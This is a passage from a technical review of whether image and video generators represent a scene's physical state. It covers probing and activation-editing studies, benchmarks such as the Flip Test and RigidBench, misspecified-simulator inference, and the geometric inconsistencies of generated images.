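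With 8 rays, the Edit Index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for injection and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering, so both methods now counted as successful. When the network could read its whole history after receiving the viewpoint, the scores were −0.79 and −0.61, so changing viewpoints alone did not make the state editable.

With 128 rays, the scores rose only from −0.02 to +0.20 and from −0.10 to +0.14, well short of success. The successful network also differed from the ordinary one because it had to predict from unknown viewpoints and pass everything through a single set of activations. The reported comparisons do not include a network that also used a single set of activations but had a fixed viewpoint, which would help separate these effects. The experiment supports the idea that training conditions can make a network's state more like a simulator's, but it is less clear which condition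 matters most.

### Edits and swaps

These edits resemble the activation swaps that researchers use to test for causal abstraction. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes the usual score as the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the simpler causal model's.

In Rayworld, Brodjian and colleagues also ran the network on the complete history of the edited world and copied its activations for the latest frame into the original run. When they copied activations from the later layers, the Edit Index reached about +0.9. This shows that the remaining layers can draw the moved disc if they receive the right activations. But the swap replaced every activation for the latest frame at that layer, so it does not show that any part of those activations represents one disc's position.

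A more precise swap would change only that part. Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for that part by learning a transformation of the activations such that swapping a few of the transformed numbers has the effect the causal model predicts. Because it trains on the outcome of the edits, it might find a way to move the disc even though the Rayworld probes did not.

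The same training can also make success too easy. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently flexible transformation can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, their transformations matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task in 100% of swaps, even though the models could not do the task. Requiring the transformation to be linear avoids this problem. Brodjian and colleagues avoid it by never training their editing methods on the results of edits.

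A successful edit can also mislead if it pushes activations outside the range the network normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple case. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The network never produces such activations by itself, and they may trigger computations that it does not normally use. Grant and colleagues found that several common editing methods do move activations outside their normal range. They stress that whether such a shift is harmless or misleading depends on what the experimenter claims. The right output after such an edit does not by itself prove that the network normally works that way.

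Brodjian and colleagues tested only small transformers of a single design in very simple worlds, and they acknowledge that recurrent networks or diffusion models may behave differently. They also scored only the next prediction, whereas a simulator would carry an edit forward. On 32 Rayworld sequences, the inverse map moved a disc in the next frame, with an Edit Index of +0.61. One frame later, the index was −0.63 and the disc was largely back on its old path. A transformer processes the earlier frames again at every step, and those frames all still showed the disc in its old place.

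The edit lasted when the researchers also rewrote the earlier frames. They calculated where the moved disc would have been in each one, used the inverse map to write those states into the network, and replaced the old frames with the network's own predictions. The earlier positions were easy to calculate because the discs move in straight lines at constant speed. Even so, the rewritten frames drifted away from what the simulator would have drawn.

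## Do today's image and video generators track a scene's physical state?

In Rayworld, a world of two discs, probes could read a disc's position from a small transformer, but edits based on those probes often failed to move the disc. Large image and video generators learned from photographs and videos whose scene parameters nobody recorded. Researchers can still run rendered images through a trained generator and compare its activations with the renderer's parameters. They can also render a first frame, let a video generator continue it, and compare the result with the simulator's continuation.

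### Depth and light in still images

In 2023, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg trained linear probes on the activations of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. They could read a rough depth map even from early steps, when the picture was still mostly noise. The same year, Bhattad and colleagues found that adding a fixed vector to StyleGAN's latent code made it output a map of depth, surface direction or albedo instead of an ordinary picture. Both groups had to take their reference maps from other networks, as with LiftedGAN's depth figures, and the generators might share those networks' errors.

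In Stable Diffusion 3.5, an encoder compresses an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 16 maps of 128 by 128 numbers. A denoising network learns to produce such maps from noise, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. In *Physically Based Rendering in the Latent Space*, Radovanovic, Gupta and colleagues (2026) encoded a rendered image of the Cornell box, a simple room that graphics researchers use as a test scene. They knew the scene's objects and light because the image was rendered, and they compared these with the 16 maps.

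The maps resemble the picture. Different objects and materials have different values, mirrors reflect the values of their surroundings, and in some maps the values vary smoothly with the angle of the light. But the lamp has negative values in places, which would mean it emits a negative amount of light. Shadows can also have positive or negative values, sometimes larger than those of the lit areas around them, whereas in a physical renderer, blocking a lamp can only reduce the light on a surface.

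Negative values could come from a simple shift, so they don't by themselves show that the encoder treats light in an unphysical way. If a map stored brightness minus 0.5, a lit wall with a brightness of 0.6 would have the value 0.1, and a shadow with a brightness of 0.1 would have the value −0.4, which is larger in magnitude. Radovanovic and colleagues considered shifting and rescaling the maps to remove the negative values, but found this ineffective for their purpose, partly because the decoder requires the original values. The maps also emphasise edges and corners, which a simple shift would not explain.

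They therefore changed the renderer so that lamps can emit negative light and surfaces can reflect it. They fitted the strengths of the lamps and surfaces to the maps of a single image by gradient descent, and trained a small network to correct the remaining errors, mainly at edges. The renderer and network could then produce maps for versions of the scene with a different camera, light or arrangement of objects. So these maps change with the scene roughly as light does. However, the fitted lamps and surfaces no longer describe real ones, and part of the match comes from the correcting network.

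The analysis also covers only the encoder, which received a finished picture that already contained the shadows in its maps. When Stable Diffusion generates an image, the denoising network, which Radovanovic and colleagues did not examine, determines where the shadows fall.

### What can probes read from a video generator?

A video generator determines how things move as well as how they look. *RIGIDBENCH* (Jain and Wu, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3D scenes in which everyday objects fall, bounce, or roll down ramps and collide. A simulator moves the objects and records their positions, orientations, velocities and contacts in each of 49 frames.

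Eight generators each received the first frame of each of 100 clips and a short description of the motion. The generators whose frames looked more like the simulator's tended to make larger errors in the objects' 3D positions, with a correlation of 0.89 across the eight models. An object covers few pixels, so a video can reproduce the background almost perfectly while the object follows the wrong path.

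The size of the position errors is less reliable. In free fall, they averaged 3.8 to 5.7 times the distance the object should have travelled, depending on the model. A video in which the object hung motionless should have an error of about 1, so the measured errors probably include large mistakes by the networks that recovered the objects' depth and motion from the generated videos. Jain and Wu also acknowledge that a first frame does not determine everything that affects the motion, so a video can differ from the simulator's and still be physically possible.

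To study the inside of a generator, Jain and Wu added different amounts of noise to 5,000 simulated videos, as in training, and ran them through Wan 2.2, an open model whose denoising network is a transformer with 30 blocks. Wan divides a video into patches, and the simulator's records show which patches contain a given object. Jain and Wu averaged the activations of those patches over a short time slot and trained probes to predict the object's state from the result. The table gives R² on new videos, which is negative when a probe does worse than always predicting the average. "Mean" is the average over all blocks and noise levels, and "best" is the highest single score.

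| Property | Linear probe, mean | Linear probe, best | Probe with hidden layer, mean | Probe with hidden layer, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.709 | 0.772 | 0.879 | 0.926 |
| Acceleration | −0.001 | 0.353 | 0.149 | 0.493 |
| Direction of contact surface | 0.096 | 0.141 | 0.049 | 0.138 |
| Orientation | 0.024 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.065 |
| Angular velocity | −0.095 | −0.023 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
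| Velocity | −14.958 | −1.497 | −0.010 | 0.278 |

Probes could also detect whether an object was touching something. The linear probe ranked a moment of contact above a moment without contact 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

When Jain and Wu shuffled the labels, the probes fell to chance. A more demanding control used an untrained copy of Wan. A linear probe read position from it with an R² of 0.388, and a probe with a hidden layer reached 0.769. Much of the position information is therefore already in the input, and training mainly makes it easier to read. The same was true of the disc positions in several versions of Rayworld.

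The linear probe's R² of −15 for velocity is weak evidence that Wan doesn't represent velocity, because something probably went wrong in fitting the probe. That score means its squared errors were about 16 times those of always predicting the average. A linear probe with 3,072 inputs and 148,303 training examples should not do nearly so badly, even if the activations contain nothing about velocity. The probe with a hidden layer gives more credible evidence that velocity is hard to read from the patches of a single time slot.

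### Removing position from Wan

Jain and Wu then tested whether Wan uses the position information. They fitted a linear probe, removed the directions it used, fitted another to what was left, and continued until position was almost unreadable or they had done this 30 times. If the columns of B are all the directions found in this way, the edited activations are

```
h̃ = h − B Bᵀ h
```

On average, this removed 34 of 3,072 dimensions. Wan's training loss, which measures how well it removes noise, rose by 0.602. Removing the same number of random dimensions raised it by 0.012. In another control, Jain and Wu shrank the directions in which the activations vary most, by just enough to remove the same total variance, and the loss rose by 0.023. Removing the position directions raised the loss more than either control did on each of the 100 clips they tested.

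Wan depends on something in these directions, but it may not be the object's position. The edit changed every patch, including those that showed only the background. Each patch's activations may encode where the patch itself lies in the picture. If so, averaging the activations of the patches that contain the object, which the simulator had already picked out, would reveal roughly where the object is, even if Wan had never tracked it. Removing this information would damage the whole video, because Wan would lack the information it needs to place each patch.

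The choice of coordinates may add to the problem. The probes predicted positions in each scene's own 3D coordinates, and the training and test videos came from the same eight scenes. If tables and floors lie at different coordinates in different scenes, a probe could predict part of an object's position from which room the object is in. The removed directions would then include some that distinguish a kitchen from a hallway.

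An edit like those in Rayworld, which changes the position of one object instead of removing all position information, would be a better test.

Jain and Wu also trained Wan further on the simulated videos. This reduced its average position error from 2.64 to 2.11 and raised the linear probe's R² from 0.709 to 0.785. The two improvements are consistent with each other, but the probes used the same videos as the extra training, and Jain and Wu did not test whether the clearer position signal caused the better motion.

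### Two frames with opposite futures

The probes in RigidBench had access to a video that already showed the motion. Predicting the motion from the first frame alone is harder. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 video generators pairs of nearly identical frames that should lead to opposite outcomes. In one simulated pair, a 20-centimetre cube rests near the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in one frame, so the cube should stay, and 2.9 centimetres past the edge in the other, so it should fall.

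A physics simulator confirmed both outcomes for each of the 150 simulated pairs. Another 150 pairs look like photographs. A model solves a pair only if both of its videos show the right outcome, so random guessing would solve 25%. Two vision-language models, which answer questions about images or videos in text, judged what each video showed, and both had to agree for a video to count as correct. The table gives the results for five of the models.

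| Model | Real pairs solved | Simulated pairs solved | Simulated pairs with the same outcome in both videos | Simulated pairs unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 31.3% | 5.3% | 67% | 25% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 25.3% | 3.3% | 74% | 21% |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 24.7% | 3.3% | 57% | 37% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 22.0% | 5.3% | 53% | 37% |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B-I2V | 9.3% | 2.0% | 21% | 77% |

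Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 had the best average, 18.3%, and no model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. These scores are below chance mainly because the models usually showed the same outcome for both frames in a pair. A generator that always made the cube fall would score 0%, although half of its videos would be correct. The models seldom swapped the two outcomes, so their errors came mostly from failing to distinguish the frames.

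Every model scored 7 to 26 percentage points higher on the real pairs than on the simulated ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that real scenes contain familiar clues, such as a cup visibly hanging over a table's edge. Some of the real tasks also depend on a difference in kind, such as whether a dropper holds dye or clear liquid, while the simulated tasks depend on a length, an angle or a ratio. The simulated images may also be less like the models' training videos, which would explain why so many of the results were unclear. Only 59 of the 300 real frames come from filmed events. The rest are edited photographs or synthetic stills, whose correct outcomes follow from how Luo and colleagues made them. The simulated pairs are therefore better evidence about physical state, although the low score on them may partly reflect unfamiliar images.

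Another experiment makes it less likely that unfamiliarity explains the whole failure. Luo and colleagues rendered groups of four frames, each the same small step from the next, in which only the middle step changed the correct outcome. A model that tracks the cube's overhang should change its prediction more often at the middle step than at the others. For the 11 generators, this difference in frequency was between −7 and +7 percentage points, and none was clearly different from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in text, changed its answer at 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the others.

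For each scene, they also rendered 30 frames that moved gradually across the boundary. The three video generators they tested on these frames showed the event almost equally often on both sides, even far from the boundary. Nano Banana Pro, an image generator, did the same, so the problem isn't specific to video.

The frames contain the information. Gemini 4 Argon, another vision-language model, predicted more than 99% of the outcomes in these gradual series when it wrote programs to measure the images. The video generators can also often draw the correct outcome when the prompt states it. Stating the outcome raised Gemini Omni Flash's score from 18.3% to 73.7%, with 86.7% of the real pairs and 60.7% of the simulated pairs solved.

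The judges make mistakes: one of them matched human labels for only 79% of a sample of 600 videos. Such errors lower the scores but are unlikely to hide a strong effect of the cube's position. Only the other judge scored the videos whose prompts stated the outcome, which made that test slightly more lenient. It recognised the stated outcome in most of Gemini Omni Flash's videos.

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result without a simulator. It kept the first frame fixed and changed one physical detail in the prompt, such as whether a car brakes gently or hard. A vision-language model then compared the two videos, and none of the nine video generators scored above 52%. Scores were highest for changes with dramatic visible effects. They averaged 40.4% for changes of force, but only 14.2% for changes of surface friction.

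### Fitting one simulator to several futures

The Flip Test compares outcomes, whereas *OneWorld* (He, Ding and Yang, 2026) uses analysis by synthesis to estimate the physical properties that generated videos imply. It gives a generator one starting scene and several actions, such as pushes on a cube, and fits a simulator's parameters to the resulting videos. Suppose the cube slides far after a gentle push, so the best-fit friction is 0.1, but stops quickly after a hard push, so the best fit is 0.6. Each video looks possible on its own, but they can't both show the same cube on the same floor.

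He and colleagues measure this by fitting the videos twice, once with separate parameters for each video and once with the same parameters for all. The shared-world gap is the increase in fitting error when the parameters are shared. For ACWM-DiT, a generator that takes actions as input, the error rose from 0.075 to 0.098 for pushing a cube, from 0.041 to 0.055 for pushing a rope, and from 0.090 to 0.125 for pouring water.

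Some increase is almost unavoidable, because shared parameters give the fit less freedom. Even videos from a single consistent world would show a gap if small drawing errors affected the separate fits. How far the gap can shrink is more informative. When He and colleagues trained a generator to make its futures physically compatible with each other, the gap for the cube fell from 0.0225 to 0.0036, and the separate fits also improved slightly. Most of ACWM-DiT's gap was therefore not inherent in the fitting method. Like the Flip Test, this measures only the videos, so a generator might still contain a consistent value for friction and fail to apply it.

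### Do generators know more than they show?

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, argue that video generators contain physical information that their outputs don't reveal. They studied existing videos, for which they needed the activations that a generator would have had while making them. A diffusion model of this kind starts from noise z and repeatedly moves it in a direction v that its network computes. Esmati and colleagues ran this process backwards from the encoded video:

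```
generation:  z ← z + Δt · v(z, t)
inversion:   z ← z − Δt · v(z, t)
```

They then trained linear probes to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes. Averaged over two standard test sets, probes on a small version of Wan were right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for probes on V-JEPA 2, a video encoder trained to predict missing parts of videos. Probes on the compressed videos that Wan receives as input scored 50%, which is chance. Those compressed videos may still contain the information in a more complicated form that a linear probe would miss, but Wan's network at least makes it much easier to read.

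They also tested whether the activations contain particular physical quantities. A simple 2D simulator launched a ball from a known position at a known velocity. A linear probe on Wan's activations predicted the starting position almost perfectly and the starting velocity with an R² of 0.88. The R² for velocity was at least 0.99 for two other generators, CogVideoX and LTX.

The tasks were very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the weak velocity scores in RigidBench. Esmati and colleagues used one ball on a simple path and asked for one velocity per video. If a probe can read the ball's position in two frames, it can calculate the velocity by subtraction, even if the generator never does. Jain and Wu's probes received the patches of one object in one short time slot, so they could read the velocity only if it was stored in those patches. Jain and Wu also added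 random noise to the videos. Esmati and colleagues argue that this puts the network in states it would not pass through when generating them. They found that plausibility was hard to read after a rough 20-step inversion (57%) but not after a 100-step one (82%), although both reproduced the video well.

It is less clear that the generators represent what they fail to show. Esmati and colleagues probed for signs of an impossible event in videos that already contained it. An object that vanishes between two frames leaves a break in its path, and a network could detect that break without being able to predict where the object should have gone. The Flip Test requires the generator to predict from a single frame whether a cube will fall, so a model could easily do well at detecting impossible events and still do badly on this test.

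Esmati and colleagues also added noise to one block of Wan at a time during video generation, and used their probes to judge how implausible the video became. Noise in blocks 3 to 5 reduced plausibility the most, while the probes worked best at block 22. The blocks where a probe works best are therefore not necessarily the ones that shape the motion. The experiment doesn't show that the early blocks handle physics, since noise in them could disrupt the video in many ways. Esmati and colleagues describe their results as correlational, with only partial causal evidence.

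Work on video encoders also suggests caution. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Joseph, Garrido and colleagues found that probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE could read an object's speed in early layers, but its direction of motion only from the middle layers onwards. The ability to tell possible from impossible videos appeared at the same depth. The two used almost perpendicular directions in the activations, whereas one might expect them to share directions if both came from one internal physical state. The direction of motion was also spread over many dimensions, and changing a few of them did not control it well. Joseph and colleagues conclude that these encoders use separate, task-specific signals rather than a compact physical state that serves many purposes.

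Information about plausibility may not always appear suddenly in the middle layers. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a probe for plausibility was already 69.8% accurate at layer 0 and peaked at only 70.1%, at layer 5.

### Absent, or present but unused?

The Flip Test can't show why the cube's overhang doesn't affect a generator's output. The network may lose information about the overhang, or it may keep it but not use it when generating the outcome. To find out, an experimenter would have to combine the Flip Test's frames with probes and edits in the same model. Wan would be a good choice because its weights are public.

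The experimenter would have Wan continue thousands of rendered frames of the cube and record its activations early in the denoising, before the video shows whether the cube falls. They would then train a probe to predict from those activations how far the cube's centre of mass is from the edge, using distances supplied by the simulator. They would need to vary the camera and the desk so that the cube's place in the picture doesn't reveal the distance. They would also need to try the same probe on the encoded first frame and on an untrained copy of Wan. If flexible probes could recover the distance from the encoded frame but not from Wan's activations, the network would probably have lost the information.

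If the probe succeeded, the experimenter would edit the activations to change the distance from 4 centimetres inside the edge to 4 centimetres past it, then let Wan finish the video. If the cube stayed on the desk, Wan might encode the distance without using it, or the edit might have been too weak to have an effect. To check, the experimenter could copy in activations from the same layers of a run whose prompt says that the cube falls. If the cube then fell, it would be reasonable to conclude that Wan encodes the distance but doesn't use it to choose the outcome.

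If the cube fell after the edit, the result would be harder to interpret. Wan's ordinary videos barely depend on which side of the edge the centre of mass lies, so an edit of a natural size should have little effect. An edit that made the cube fall might have pushed the activations outside their normal range, or changed something that represents falling rather than the distance.

Copying all the activations between the two runs of a pair would not help, because both runs usually show the same outcome. The existing results also can't be combined to answer the question, because they come from different scenes and different sizes of Wan. Jain and Wu probed a version with 5 billion parameters, Esmati and colleagues probed one with 1.3 billion, and Luo and colleagues tested one with 14 billion.

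## When does a good fit mislead?

A low fitting error means some setting of a renderer's parameters reproduces the image. Other settings may reproduce it equally well, even if the renderer is correct. The fit can also mislead if the renderer leaves out part of the physics, the image doesn't show a consistent scene, or a quite different model predicts the same data.

### Highlights that turn into paint

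Take a slightly glossy ball with an albedo of 0.5 everywhere. The lamp and the camera are both far away in the same direction. Where the surface is tilted away from them by an angle θ, its brightness is

```
brightness = 0.5 · cos θ + 0.3 · (cos θ)²⁰
```

The first term is the matte reflection. The second is the highlight, which fades quickly away from the middle of the ball. Suppose someone fits a matte renderer, which has only the first term but can choose the albedo or the shape:

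| True tilt | Matte part | Highlight | Brightness | Fitted albedo, if the shape is known | Fitted tilt, if the albedo is 0.8 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0° |
| 15° | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 38° |
| 30° | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 56° |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 72° |

If the fit is given the shape, it returns a dull ball with a pale spot painted on it. If it instead assumes a single albedo of 0.8, it returns a more pointed ball, whose surface turns away from the camera too quickly. Both answers match every pixel exactly. The error would show only if the fit had less freedom. For example, with the shape and the true albedo of 0.5 both fixed, the matte renderer can't produce the pixel value of 0.80 in the middle.

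A second photograph under a different light also shows that the painted spot is wrong. If the lamp moves 40 degrees to one side, the real highlight moves to the part of the surface that faces halfway between the lamp and the camera. The painted spot stays in the middle, where the matte renderer now predicts a brightness of 0.61, but the real ball's brightness there is 0.47.

*GAN2X* uses this principle on generated images, where no one can move a real lamp. Like GAN2Shape, it has StyleGAN2 draw the object from new viewpoints and under new lights. Its renderer includes highlights:

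```
colour = τ( k_a · A + k_d · ( max(0, n·l) · A + K_s · max(0, n·h)^P ) )
```

A is the albedo, n the direction the surface faces, l the direction of the lamp, and h the direction halfway between the lamp and the camera. The ambient light has strength k_a and the lamp has strength k_d. τ brightens the darker tones. K_s sets the strength of the highlight and P its sharpness, or shininess. K_s and P can vary across the surface, so lips can be shinier than cheeks.

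The comparison below used 500 generated faces. Unsup3d and GAN2Shape have matte renderers, and highlights ended up in their albedo.

| Method | Albedo error (× 10⁻²) | Error in surface direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unsup3d | 3.21 | 18.7° |
| GAN2Shape | 3.05 | 21.8° |
| GAN2X | 2.16 | 12.7° |
| GAN2X without highlights | 2.25 | 12.9° |
| GAN2X without its smoothness penalty | 2.28 | 12.6° |

Removing highlights from the GAN2X renderer raised the albedo error by only 0.09, about a tenth of GAN2X's lead over GAN2Shape, so most of the improvement must come from other changes, such as a more detailed description of the surface. The penalty that favours similar materials where colours are similar mattered about as much for albedo as the highlights did. But highlights cover only a small part of a face, so averaging over the whole face may understate their effect. The reference values are also uncertain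 because they came from another network, trained on people photographed under controlled lights.

A more complete renderer also has more parameters, and the image may not determine all of them. For example, GAN2X wrongly assigned high shininess to car tyres. The fitted highlights on the tyres were too weak for their sharpness to affect the picture much, so fitting the image did not correct the error.

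### Errors that more data cannot correct

Statisticians study wrong simulators in simulation-based inference, which estimates a simulator's parameters by comparing its output with observations, often using a network trained on simulated examples. A simulator is misspecified if no parameter setting can reproduce the process that generated the data, so there is no true setting to find. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explain that standard Bayesian estimates then usually settle on the parameters whose predictions are closest to the data. More data make the estimate more certain but no more meaningful.

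*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2025) uses a pendulum simulator that leaves out friction, so the swings never shrink. Suppose a real pendulum starts with an amplitude of 2, which shrinks in proportion to exp(−0.5t) over ten seconds. If it swings fast enough, the best-fitting steady swing has nearly the right frequency but an amplitude of only about 0.4, so leaving out friction badly distorts one parameter and barely affects the other.

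The answer also depends on how the method measures closeness. Kelly and colleagues used four standard methods to fit the same wrong model to the same series of 100 values. The model's only parameter, between −1 and 1, controlled the correlation between neighbouring values. Neighbouring values in the series were uncorrelated, so the sensible answer was 0. Two methods gave estimates near 0, a third gave an estimate at the edge of the allowed range, and the fourth returned several separate peaks away from 0.

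Disagreement between two estimation methods can be a sign that the simulator is wrong. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) compared a neural estimator with a slower, well-established sampling method. The two gave nearly the same answers when the simulator was right, but considerably different ones when it was wrong. Low error on held-out simulations doesn't show that the simulator is right, because those simulations come from the same simulator.

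Another common check is to run the simulator with the fitted parameters and compare its output with the data. A poor match can mean that the simulator is wrong, but *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (2022) points out that it can also mean that the search for the parameters failed. A good match is not conclusive either. Ruhlmann and colleagues give an example in which the simulator adds a fixed offset λ to the quantity of interest:

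```
data:       y = θ* + noise
simulator:  x = θ + λ + noise
best fit:   θ = θ* − λ
```

A renderer with a coding error might place every head 5 centimetres farther away than requested. Fitting it to photographs of a head at 100 centimetres would then give an estimate of 95 centimetres. The renderings would match the photographs perfectly, and adding a million more photographs would not change the estimate. By the usual definition, this renderer isn't misspecified, because it can reproduce the data.

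Observations with known parameters would reveal the mistake. Ruhlmann and colleagues train an estimator on 50,000 simulations and then correct it with 10 to 1,000 such observations. They report better estimates than standard methods on synthetic tasks and on measurements from real laboratory devices. In one device, a camera photographs a coloured lamp through two polarising filters, and the simulator omits some of the optics.

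This remedy is hard to apply to image generators, because a head generated by StyleGAN has no real distance to measure. The researcher has to calibrate the fit on photographs or realistic renders and assume that the fit's errors are similar on generated images.

One can also compare only the features that the simulator can reproduce. In the ball example, ignoring all points tilted by less than 30 degrees would leave fitted albedos between 0.50 and 0.52. *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2023) trains a network to find such features automatically. In its test on a misspecified population model, the standard estimate fell outside the range the prior allowed, while the new one lay around the true parameters. But *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) finds that no existing method fully solves the problem when the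 simulator's basic structure is wrong.

### Pictures of no single scene

A renderer draws everything in a scene with the same camera and lights. Nothing forces an image generator to do this, so it may draw two chairs whose shadows imply different lights. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, tested whether the geometry of generated images differs systematically from that of photographs. They used captioning networks to caption photographs of rooms and streets, then gave the captions to several diffusion models.

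They first trained a classifier to tell generated images from photographs by their pixels. For the hardest tests, they kept only images that this classifier misclassified or classified with low confidence, to exclude those with obvious flaws in colour or texture. Three other classifiers then classified these images without access to their pixels. One received only line segments, another received a perspective field (an estimate of how each pixel's line of sight relates to the horizon and the vertical), and the third received the outlines of objects and their shadows.

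Sarkar and colleagues scored the classifiers by how often they rated a random generated image as more likely to be generated than a random photograph, where guessing gives 0.5. On the indoor images where the pixel classifier scored 0.51, the line classifier scored 0.82. On the corresponding outdoor images, the perspective classifier scored 0.84. The researchers trained these classifiers on images from one generator, Kandinsky 3, but the classifiers also worked on images from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly. They didn't work on images from DeepFloyd, although classifiers trained on DeepFloyd images could detect those.

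These scores show that the geometry differs, but not that it is impossible. For example, if a generator tended to draw rooms straight on, a classifier could learn that tendency even if every room was drawn correctly. Maps of the regions that most influenced the classifiers give more direct evidence of impossible geometry. In the published examples, they highlight real mistakes, such as shadows that point in inconsistent directions, but a few examples can't show how common such mistakes are.

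The classifiers also detected different things. On difficult indoor images from Stable Diffusion XL, the line and perspective classifiers each flagged 87%, mostly the same images. The shadow classifier flagged 65%, and only 2% of the images got past all three. These figures don't account for false alarms on photographs, so they don't measure the share of images with errors. But they suggest that an image can pass a perspective check and still have the wrong shadows.

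Sarkar and colleagues concluded that the generators of the time could not produce accurate perspective and shadows, and speculated that more training data alone would not fix this. Two years later, *ControlVP* (2025) still treated inconsistent vanishing points as an open problem and offered a tool for correcting them by hand. It mostly discusses the same generation of models, including Stable Diffusion XL and Kandinsky 3, so it provides little evidence about the generators of 2026.

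For analysis by synthesis, the difficulty is that a fit returns its best scene even if no scene is right. Suppose a generated picture shows three shelves whose edges should be parallel. In a photograph, lines along the edges would all meet at one vanishing point. In the generated picture, they follow

```
y = 0        y = 100 − 0.5x        y = −100 + 0.4x
```

The first line meets the second at x = 200 and the third at x = 250. A least-squares fit still returns a single vanishing point, at about (222, −7), which misses the lines by 7, 3 and 4 pixels. If someone can locate the lines to within a pixel, errors this large mean that either the edges are not parallel in the scene or the picture is inconsistent, even though the errors are small compared with the image's width of 1,024 pixels.

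The average error over an image can hide a large local one. Suppose the brightness of a 100-by-100-pixel shadow is off by 0.3 in the rendering. In a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image, this adds only 0.0009 to the mean squared error, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 adds 0.0025. A map of the errors would show the shadow clearly, as a solid patch among scattered noise.

Even an error map helps only if the renderer can't reproduce the inconsistency. A renderer that allows crooked shelves will fit the three lines with a bent shelf. If the floor's albedo can vary freely, the renderer will reproduce the wrong shadow as part of the floor's colour, just as the matte renderer reproduced the highlight as part of the ball's colour. It is worth repeating the fit with a more restricted renderer, such as one with straight shelves and a single-colour floor, and checking where the error rises.

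In GAN2X, StyleGAN2's images of the same object were slightly inconsistent, so the shape that best fitted all of them visibly failed to match the original picture. GAN2X therefore ends by adjusting the shape and materials slightly to fit that picture. A test on real faces suggests that this improved the shape rather than merely hiding the mismatch, since the adjustment reduced the average distance between the reconstructed faces and 3D scans of the same people from 2.21 to 2.08.

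### Rival models and contested images

Sometimes models that work quite differently predict the same data about equally well, as the six face networks did for people's judgements of random frontal renders. Guo, Schütt and colleagues also searched for faces on which these networks' predictions would differ (*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, 2026).

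All six networks had the same architecture, VGG-16. Two had learned to identify people and two were autoencoders, with one of each pair trained on renders and the other on photographs. The fifth estimated the parameters of the Basel Face Model, and the sixth classified ordinary objects. Guo and colleagues took the distance between a network's activations for two faces as its prediction of how different they look. Then 864 people arranged face pairs in order of how different the two faces seemed, six pairs at a time.

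To find pairs on which the networks disagreed, Guo and colleagues let each network in turn play the part of the human participants. They scored a set of pairs by

```
usefulness = −exp( −10 · (own − rival) )
```

Here "own" is how well a second copy of the network, trained from a different random start, predicts the first copy's answers, and "rival" is how well the best of the other five networks predicts them. When own is 0.90, the usefulness is −0.02 if rival is 0.50, −0.61 if it is 0.85, and −1.65 if it is 0.95. The formula therefore gives much lower scores to sets of faces on which the wrong network would predict better than the copy. Guo and colleagues averaged the score over all networks and layers, then used gradient ascent to change the faces and raise the score, with limits that kept them looking like faces.

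| Faces | Random pairs | Contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal renders | No significant differences | The identification network and autoencoder trained on renders did worse than the other four |
| Renders of turned heads | Some significant differences | The inverse-rendering network and the autoencoder trained on photographs did best |
| StyleGAN3 portraits | The identification network trained on photographs did best | The identification network trained on photographs and the object classifier did best |

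Inverse rendering predicted human judgements of random frontal faces well, but so did its five rivals. The contested frontal faces counted against two of those rivals but did not establish that people invert a renderer. The inverse-rendering network had trained on faces from the Basel model, and it did well on new faces from that model but was not among the best on StyleGAN3's portraits. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that similarity between training and test images may explain some of the differences. None of the networks predicted a person's judgements as well as other people's judgements did.

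### Would the method recognise the right answer?

A further problem with comparisons to the brain is that nobody knows the right answer. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with artificial networks of known architecture. They recorded 3,000 units from a layer of one network while it processed 3,200 images of synthetic objects, and compared the recordings with six candidate networks. One candidate always had the correct architecture, usually with different random starting weights.

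The most common method uses linear regression to predict each recorded unit's activity from a candidate network's activations. It scored the correct architecture highest for most layers, but not all. For example, ResNet18 has no recurrent connections, but some of its layers were matched best by CORnet-S, which does. A researcher who didn't know which network had been recorded would have wrongly concluded that it was recurrent.

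Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same images relative to each other, ranked the correct architecture first in every case, but some wrong candidates scored almost as high. The margin grew when Han, Poggio and Cheung recorded all the units. Photographs and rendered objects distinguished the networks better than pictures of texture and noise did.

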